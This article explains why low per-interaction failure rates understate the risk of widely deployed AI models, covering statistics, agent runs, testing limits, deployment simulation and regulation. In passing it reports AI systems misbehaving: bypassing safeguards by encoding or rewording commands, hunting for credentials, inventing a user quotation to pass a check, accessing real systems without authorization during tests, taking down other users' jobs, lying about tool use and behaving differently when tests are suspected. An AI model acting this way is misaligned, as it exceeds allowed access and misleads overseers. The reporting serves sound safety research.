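# Why per-interaction failure rates understate the risk of a widely deployed AI model

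## What a per-interaction failure rate measures

A per-interaction failure rate is the share of an AI model's interactions, drawn from a stated mix of inputs, in which a defined failure occurs. An interaction can be one message, one conversation or one agent run, in which the model works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Developers of language models estimate these rates by having people or other models read a model's output, and they publish some of them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The published rates are often far below one percent, and developers cite them as a reason to think a model is safe enough to use. Critics reply that a low rate offers little reassurance when a billion people use the same product, every copy of the model shares the same weaknesses, and some users search for inputs that make it fail.

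### The release argument

In its simplest form, the argument is that deploying a model is acceptable because the developer looked for a bad behaviour and found it only rarely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a figure that could support this argument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude family, gave the model to a limited set of partners in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work. Automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, or fewer than one in 10,000. A completion is a single stretch of model output, and a long agent run can contain hundreds of them. Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the same upper limit for much the same behaviour. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards,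 and Fable 5.1 went on general release.

The percentage does not show how serious the bypass attempts were. Those by Mythos Preview were never subtle and often failed. The model made them to complete the user's task, and monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception. A separate automatic check blocked several of the Fable 5.1 attempts that Anthropic describes. One could add that human engineers also work around broken permission systems, and that no employer expects a rate of zero from them.

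Anthropic's formal risk assessments also consider more than how rare failures are. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, separates the chance that the model attempts a harmful action from the chance that the attempt succeeds, and puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, among other things, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, where misalignment means roughly that a model acts against what its developer and users intend. Low expected harm is a better reason to release a model than a low failure rate, but a low failure rate alone does not establish that expected harm is low.

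### What Anthropic counted

The 0.01% figure refers to circumventing a restriction to achieve some version of the user's goal. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did this mostly when it lacked access that the task required or when a bug or outage blocked it. When it lacked Slack or GitHub credentials, it sometimes searched for them in the resources it could reach. When a classifier that approves commands was down, the model sometimes tried unsuccessfully to bypass it by encoding the commands.

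The count covers only Anthropic's internal traffic, which for Fable 5.1 included test transcripts as well as ordinary work by staff. It excludes public use, such as requests for recipes or legal advice. It also misses any bypass that the automated pipeline failed to flag, and records it as a success. The reported rate, "less than 0.01%", is an upper limit, and the exact figure could be just under it or far below it. Two models with the same limit therefore don't necessarily misbehave equally often.

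### An average over inputs and over chance

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can turn out well on one occasion and badly on the next. Write p(x) for the elicitation probability of an input x: the chance that x produces the failure when the model answers it once. Write D(x) for the share of x in the input distribution, the mix of requests and situations that the model meets. The per-interaction failure rate r is then

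r = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

A per-interaction failure rate is an average over both the inputs and the model's randomness, so very different models can have the same rate. A rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every input has a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, or that one input in every 10,000 always fails and the rest never do. A tester who draws a single sample of ordinary traffic could not tell these two models apart. A user who knew the bad input could make the second model fail at will, but would need thousands of attempts to make the first one fail. Mythos Preview is probably closer to the second model, because its bypasses cluster around missing permissions and outages.

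If D changes, r changes too, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during such a test, a rate of one in 47,000. After a fourth incident came to light, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, despite the additional incident, because most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Both rates are calculated correctly,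 but someone deciding whether to run another hacking test would want the one based on the smaller set of transcripts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw a far higher rate when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Comparing this with the 0.01% figure shows that it is unsafe to apply a rate from everyday office use to a hacking exercise. The comparison can't show how much the change in inputs raised the rate, because the model, the unit and the definition of failure also differ. Anthropic had given a similar warning about one of its Mythos Preview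 figures, noting that the rate of cover-ups might be higher in other kinds of deployment.

Test inputs are also unusual because the model may recognise them as tests. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2, announced in November 2026, during an automated behavioural audit. In 43% of transcripts, the readings indicated that the model thought it was being tested and that this influenced a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct the audit's rates or even tell whether they are too high or too low.

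### Messages, conversations and agent runs

Suppose a model fails in one message in 10,000, and each failure is independent. About one in 1,000 conversations with ten model messages then contains a failure, as do about 4.9% of agent runs with 500 completions, or one run in twenty. A developer could truthfully publish a failure rate of 0.01%, 0.1% or 4.9% for the same model, depending on whether it counts messages, conversations or agent runs.

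The rate per run depends on whether failures are independent. If they cluster so completely that a run with one failure fails at every step, only one run in 10,000 goes wrong. In this example, the rate per completion leaves the rate per run uncertain by a factor of almost 500 until somebody measures how failures cluster.

Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, show the effect of the unit in real data. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that 9.26% of attempts succeeded when the product ran without its dedicated defences against such attacks. Counted by scenario, the attacker got through at least once in 31 of 40, or 78%. (Both figures describe the product more than the model. A classifier passed 95% of the requests to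 an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded on the few hundred requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.)

The two percentages together also imply that the elicitation probability p(x) must have varied enormously from one scenario to another. If every attempt had had the same 9.26% chance of eliciting the behavior, the probability of all 200 attempts failing to elicit it in a given scenario would have been about four in a billion, yet this happened in nine scenarios.

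The units vary even within one system card. For Mythos Preview and its earlier versions, Anthropic reports restriction bypasses per completion, cover-ups per interaction and per transcript, and attempts to escalate access per training episode (about 0.2%). A reader cannot rank these behaviours by frequency without knowing how many completions a typical transcript or episode contains.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

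People who call a failure "rare" may be referring to any of four quantities: the failure rate per interaction, the expected count (the rate multiplied by the exposure, which is the number of interactions in a stated period), the chance of at least one failure in that period, or the chance of many failures at once. Two services can have the same rate and expected count but differ in the other two quantities. Suppose a service handles 10,000 interactions a day with a failure rate of one in 10,000. In one version, failures are independent. In the other, a shared trigger makes 100 interactions fail together on one day in every hundred, and nothing fails on the remaining days.

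| Quantity | Independent failures | Failures in batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected count per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 or more failures in a day | practically zero | 1% |

The per-interaction failure rate doesn't help an operator choose between batched and independent failures. An operator who wants as few days with failures as possible should prefer batches, which leave 99 days in 100 clean, while one with enough staff to clean up five failures a day, but not a hundred, should prefer independent failures.

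The largest AI products have very high exposure. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT sent more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, when the service was reaching 700 million weekly users, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). That is a little over four messages a day for each weekly user. By November 2, 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a statement by its consumer product lead, Adam Fry, relayed by the investment research firm Sacra. At the same ratio, they would send about 5 billion messages a day. The ratio may well have risen, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. However, ChatGPT runs on several models, so the exposure of any one of them is smaller than the total.

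The 0.01% figure is an upper bound on the failure rate of one company's internal coding agents, while the 5 billion daily messages go to another company's chatbot. Their product, half a million a day, is therefore not a meaningful estimate of failures.

A higher volume of interactions raises the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one, without changing the failure rate. Correlation, the tendency of failures to occur together, makes many failures at once more likely but doesn't change the rate or the expected number. Adversaries raise the rate itself because they replace the ordinary distribution of inputs with inputs they choose.

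### Severity

A failure rate also doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. The Fable 5.1 behaviours that Anthropic places under the 0.01% ceiling include rewording a routine command so that a malfunctioning security check would not recognise it, and inventing a quotation from the user to satisfy a check that guarded a deletion. Each occurrence adds one to the count, however serious it is. Estimating expected harm requires weighting each failure by its consequences, and a few grave failures can then outweigh thousands of trivial ones.

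Anthropic makes a related point about Mythos Preview, which it calls its best-aligned model up to that time but probably also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but whose clients hire him for harder climbs and follow him to more dangerous places. A more capable model can do more harm when it fails, and the average user often finds its work hard to follow. Users also give it more freedom and watch it less. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation job, and it took down all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, the expected harm is five times as great.

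The evidence for this is limited as measurement. It consists of a few dozen significant incidents and the developer's interpretation of them, and the worst incidents all involved versions that preceded some of the most effective training changes. But between the Mythos Preview card in April and the Fable 5.1 card in September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", while its published ceiling on restriction bypasses stayed at 0.01%. It cited greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for the models released in November.

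## How the number of interactions changes the risk

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that every interaction with a model has the same small chance p of failing, and that failures are independent. One interaction goes well with probability 1 − p, and n interactions all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. The chance then depends only on np, the expected count. For a failure rate of one in a million:

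| Interactions | Expected count | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model is expected to fail once in a million interactions, there is still a 37% chance that it won't fail at all over that many interactions, a 37% chance that it will fail exactly once and a 26% chance that it will fail two or more times. The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one failure because the two are nearly equal when the expected number is below about 0.1.

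At high volumes, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a developer halves the failure rate of a service that had ten expected failures a month. The expected number falls to five, but the chance of at least one only falls from 99.995% to 99.3%. The fix halves the expected damage if each failure does about the same amount, but achieves almost nothing if the first failure does nearly all the damage.

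Some inputs are more likely to cause a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore give each query its own probability of failure, which they call its elicitation probability. Their aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure, calculated as one minus the product of every query's chance of going well. If the queries are drawn independently from one distribution, the expected aggregate risk is the same as if every query failed at the average rate. The table therefore still holds when inputs vary, although the variation makes the average rate harder to measure.

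Dependence between failures matters more. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates failure rates by sampling the same prompts many times, and describes independence as a practical approximation. Shared model state or server problems could make responses fail together. The chance of at least one failure could then be much lower than the table suggests, as in the earlier example of failures in batches.

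Even at high volume, some possible failures may never happen. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release because of the scale of use. Its method can study outputs expected only once in a hundred trillion samples. At five billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's estimated volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 5,000 times a day, while a one-in-a-hundred-trillion failure would happen about once in 55 years.

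### Long agent runs

The same formula applies within a single agent run. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step and takes 5,000 steps, the chance of at least one failure is 39%. A company that starts 1,000 such runs should expect about 500 failures, spread over roughly 390 runs.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky. More generally, the chance of at least one failure depends on the sum of the hazards, where the hazard is the chance of failing at a given step if nothing has failed before. Suppose a developer measures a hazard of 1 in 10,000 at each of the first 500 steps. The chance of at least one failure in the run is 61% if the hazard then doubles for the remaining 4,500 steps, and 24% if it halves.

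Researchers disagree about how the hazard changes during a task. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that it might be roughly constant. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on, but argues that the usual data cannot show this. Those data compare success on different tasks of different lengths. If the tasks also differ in difficulty, the average hazard across them can appear to fall even when the hazard within each task is constant.

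Running the same task several times gives better evidence. Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For five frontier models in one release of the data, the results suggest that the hazard does not fall, but they depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In a later release, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained its estimates of human working time.

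*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard rises during a run, but its projections are hard to reconcile with its average reliability of 0.61 per step. That average implies about 2% success over eight steps, but the paper projects 42%. Until there is better evidence, the 39% failure rate per step is best treated as a baseline.

All of these studies measure whether the agent completes its task, not whether it does something harmful. An agent that makes a mistake at step 40 may correct it at step 60 and still succeed, so compounding every mistake overstates the chance that the task fails. But if it discloses a secret at step 40, no later step can undo the disclosure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish recovered errors from safety failures in this way in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

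They also give an example of a mistake that outlasts the run. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account's name.

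Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. Resetting the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 runs. The sample contains only failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents recover. But the results suggest that an early error can affect much of what follows, which is a reason to doubt that steps fail independently.

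### What an average hides

A low average failure rate can hide a high rate on a small class of inputs. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on a class that makes up one in 10,000 interactions, and never fails on anything else. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. A million interactions would include about 100 from that class, and the model would fail on about one of them on average.

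For most users of this model, the risk is zero. For someone whose interactions all fall in the class where failures occur, the risk per interaction is 10,000 times the published figure, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 interactions is 63%. If that class were questions about a rare drug interaction, the published rate would be of little use to patients who take those drugs.

The total also depends on who uses the model. If the bad class's share doubles to one interaction in 5,000, the overall rate doubles to two in a million, even though the model hasn't changed. If total use doubles at the same time, the expected number of failures quadruples. This could easily happen when a product expands into a new country or profession, since new users bring new kinds of requests. A developer who multiplies last year's rate by this year's volume would expect only half the failures that occur.

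Medical questions provide a real example of concentrated failure. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a set of questions called RadSaFE-200 and found that the worst errors clustered in a small subset. All 34 models got the highest-risk question wrong, and 33 of them made an error that the study classed as high-risk. On several questions, the high-risk error rate was above 60% even when averaged over six ways of deploying the models, some of which gave them reference material. A clinical model's average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on a particular question. The study's percentages don't measure error rates in ordinary medical use, because nobody knows how often patients or doctors ask such questions.

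### The objection that benefits grow too

An obvious reply to anyone who multiplies a failure rate by billions of interactions is that the benefits multiply as well. Let each interaction bring an average benefit b, and let each failure cost h. The expected net value of n interactions is then

n(b − ph).

If one interaction is worth having, increasing the number of interactions makes their total value larger and can't make it negative. On this view, a large number of failures mostly shows that a service is popular. Splitting the service into ten identical companies, each with a tenth of the users, would cut the failures per company by 90% without protecting anybody. Refusing to release the model wouldn't reduce failures to zero either, because its users would turn to other models, websites or their own guesswork, which also fail.

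Societies often accept this reasoning. Britain's workplace safety regulator is the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the annual risk of death to the public from the use of gas in the late 1990s as 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over the population of Great Britain. With about 57 million people, that is nearly 40 deaths a year. HSE nevertheless places the risk below the level that people often regard as broadly acceptable. (It adds that gas incidents still cause public concern, particularly when landlords skip simple safety checks to save money.)

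The objection seems right for harms that are small, reversible and independent. For example, a chatbot might sometimes convert a recipe's measurements wrongly and spoil a dinner. As use grows, spoiled dinners increase in proportion to good ones, and their total becomes more predictable. If failures are independent and the expected count is 10,000, the actual count will usually be within a few percent of that, so a company can budget for complaints and refunds. More use also reveals faults sooner, and every user benefits when the developer fixes them.

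How much a developer should spend on making a service safer depends on the number of interactions, even if the decision to offer the service doesn't. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and prevents one failure per million interactions, and each failure does $1,000 of damage. For a service with 100 million interactions a year, the safeguard prevents $100,000 of damage and isn't worth the money. For a service with 100 billion, it prevents $100 million. So it may be negligent for the developer of a large service to accept a failure rate that is good enough for a small one, even if both services do more good than harm.

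### Low stakes and high stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates low-stakes situations from the problem of handling catastrophes, which helps to show where the objection applies. In a low-stakes situation, no handful of decisions makes much difference, and only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the model starts to behave badly on a new kind of input, its developers can then correct it before anything irreversible happens. Good average behaviour is not enough for handling catastrophes, which Christiano treats as the other part of the problem.

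In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on current data can take effect. Their product ρk bounds the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. The stakes are low only if ρk is small compared with the total value that could be lost.

Since k counts decisions, it grows with volume. A service that answers five billion messages a day and takes two weeks to retrain will send 70 billion answers before retraining finishes. Even if no answer could do more than one cent of damage, the bound on total damage would be $700 million. The actual damage would come near that only if almost every answer did the full cent of damage, but the example shows that trivial harm per interaction doesn't guarantee low stakes.

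Low stakes also don't guarantee safety. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes a world in which every big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things could still get steadily worse without any single decision standing out. The systems' average behavior is then bad, and the developer's measure of failure doesn't capture it.

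Irreversible harm does not by itself defeat the objection mathematically. Suppose the first failure ends the service for good and causes a loss L. The expected benefit up to that point is b(1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, and the expected loss is L(1 − (1 − p)^n). The expected benefit is greater whenever b > pL, regardless of n. Someone who trusts the estimates of p and L and only wants to maximise expected value should still release the model if b > pL.

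In a low-stakes setting, underestimating p does limited damage because the developer learns from the failures and fixes the problem. When harm cannot be undone, the estimate has to be right before the first failure, but for very rare failures it may rest on little evidence. This is a reason to begin with few users, even when the expected value of a wide release looks positive.

Many people also refuse to accept some harms, whatever the benefits. Jones and colleagues focus on the chance of at least one failure partly because a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. Their test cases include instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. If a model's help led to a mass poisoning, few people would think its help with many everyday tasks, such as writing emails, made up for it. For such failures, the relevant number is the chance of at least one, which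 rises with use.

HSE similarly criticises purely utility-based criteria, which compare costs with benefits, because they set no upper bound on risk. It believes society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely, and others because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely. Its upper limits for an individual's annual risk of death are 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk in the wider interest of society. Apart from exceptional cases, HSE treats a risk above these limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits.

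Because these limits apply to individuals, they do not automatically penalise popular services. If a chatbot gains a million users, the risk to each existing user from their own conversations stays the same. But more use can raise the risk to people who never use the product, so total volume still matters under these limits. For example, a hospital patient faces slightly more risk with each additional agent run that might damage the hospital's computers, whoever starts it.

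Public concern can lead to strict rules even when the measured risk is low. In 1993, four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in England. The historic risk of death in such activities was low, as stated in the consultation on new rules, but Britain still introduced licensing for commercial providers in 1996. It normally reserves licensing for activities such as making explosives or running nuclear installations.

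Aviation regulators limit the failure rate and also consider the size of the fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, divides the number of times a failure is expected to occur during the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type by their total flying hours. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". According to *AC 25.1309-1*, an article about the guidance on Kris Yotam's wiki, this means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the whole life of all aeroplanes of that type, or numerically that its probability is one in a billion or less.

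The International Federation of Airworthiness explains why each failure condition is limited to one occurrence per billion hours. The overall objective is less than one accident per 10 million hours, and a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. If a fleet flies 50 million hours in its lifetime and every condition is at its limit, each has about a 5% chance of occurring, and the expected number of accidents from all 100 is five.

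Aviation partly accepts the argument that more use may bring more accidents, because its numerical limit on failure rates stays the same when more aeroplanes are flying. But the FAA also tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, and requires that no such failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

### User thresholds in law

Some laws already base a service's duties on its number of users. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes extra obligations on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Recital 76 in the act's preamble equates this threshold with 10% of the EU's population and argues that systemic risks may have a "disproportionate impact" above it.

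In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. It had reported 159 million monthly EU users for the six months to March, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties such as assessing and mitigating the service's systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). These include risks to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security.

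Under the EU's AI Act, regulators also consider reach when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and also lists the number of registered end-users as a criterion. In China, providers of services that imitate human interaction must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

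The think tank CERRE's *What is the harm in size* (2021) observes that such laws assume a service's size is related to its potential for harm. This is plausible for total harm, but it doesn't show that large services do more harm per user. The thresholds make sense even if they don't, because a risk assessment has a large fixed cost and can prevent more harm at a bigger service.

User numbers are a crude measure of exposure. Four chatbots with 40 million EU users each would all fall below the Digital Services Act's threshold, but together they would serve about as many people as ChatGPT. Someone who asks one question a month also counts the same as someone who sends a hundred messages a day.

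## What testing can show about rare failures

### A test with no failures

Suppose a developer tests a model n times and sees no failures. If failures are independent and occur at a rate p, the chance of this result is again about e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, and statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley set out in 1983, to surgeons who might otherwise call a technique safe because it has not yet harmed anyone.

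If a million test samples produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three in a million. At five billion messages a day, that rate would mean about 15,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show this. To be 95% confident that the expected number of failures over a period is below one, a developer needs about three times as many failure-free tests as the service has interactions in that period. For one year at five billion messages a day, that is about 5.5 trillion tests.

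A single observed failure still leaves a wide range of plausible failure rates. *First time seeing a rare event* gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.1/n to 4.7/n for the true rate after one failure in n tests. If one failure occurs in a million samples, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 10 million to nearly five in a million.

The bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. Clustering also weakens the result. If a failure usually affects a whole conversation, a million messages from 10,000 long conversations may provide little more evidence than 10,000 independent tests.

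### Very high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how anyone could show that a complex program meets a target such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

Their argument assumes that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through a further t hours is then

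t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours without failure, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. The same reasoning applies to a model's interactions. A model that has handled a million interactions without failure has a 50% chance of handling the next million without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of doing so for the next billion.

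These numbers assume no prior knowledge of the system, but a developer usually has some before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but show that confidence in the system would then have to come almost entirely from that prior knowledge. In one of their examples, an engineer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the system meets that target before the test begins.

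A good track record doesn't supply that much confidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, this gives 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next release is unsafe. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new system is similar to the old ones.

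A fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so the hours a program ran without failure before the fix are weaker evidence of its reliability afterward. This problem is probably greater for language models, because retraining can change a model's answers to almost any input.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that their 1993 paper gave no hard numerical limit on what testing can show, though many later writers cited it for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. They still stand by the paper's basic message, but note that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. It then matters more whether the simulated environment is faithful and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. Language models seem to be in this position. A large developer can generate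 a million replies fairly easily, so much depends on whether the inputs are realistic and whether the grader recognises a failure.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that takes its test inputs from recent use. The developer randomly samples user messages from conversations with the current model and cuts off each conversation after the sampled message. The new model then writes the next reply.

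An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the developer adds any important ones to its list of known misbehaviours. For each behaviour on the list, another model grades the replies using a fixed prompt. The share of replies that fail is the forecast for the new model. If the model is released, the developer grades a sample of real replies in the same way and compares their failure rate with the forecast.

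Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, involving four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 behaviours, including forbidden content, such as hate, and misaligned actions, such as lying about tool use. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files.

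The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The following examples for GPT-5.4 show the range, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
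| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It also predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, but their rate rose. Its largest error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search.

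OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, which makes them more credible than forecasts that a company reveals only after the event. The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. The results above, however, come from a second set, which the team filed on April 20 after improving the simulation. The model had been released by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes in the figures it was using for comparison, and both corrections made its method look worse.

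One can also forecast the new model's failure rates without simulation, by assuming that they will equal the old model's. The simulation came closer than this assumption did for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI argues that these behaviours matter most, which seems right, although nobody knows before the release which ones they will be.

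The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the usual tests in 7.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the real rates came from the same deployment, any difference from them had to come from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves real users.

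The remaining problem is that old conversations may not resemble new ones. This problem was smaller in these releases, but it could be much larger for a model with new abilities, because old conversations can't include requests for things that nobody yet knew a model could do. The method also tests one reply at a time, so it doesn't capture how users and the new model adapt to each other over a conversation.

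### Models that recognise tests

Replaying real conversations also helps with models that behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of conventional tests. The conventional tests often had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions.

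The researchers also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model is overseen. It appeared in 0.12% of real replies and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 76% of replies in tests for reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had taken part in. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations that an older model began, and the older model's style might give it an extra clue that it is being tested. A method that hides the signs of a test may also need regular checking as models get better at spotting them.

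Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because one run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services.

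A third model then compared pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and picked the one it judged to be real. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of the material, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The experiment used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff on coding tasks, so it's unclear how well the approach would work for agents that deal with customers or bank accounts.

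### Testing with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat these tests exactly. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users shared what they wrote in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 64% of the time, slightly better than chance.

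Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. They found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-million problem, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last one.

With WildChat, errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents and tools than for the rest. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

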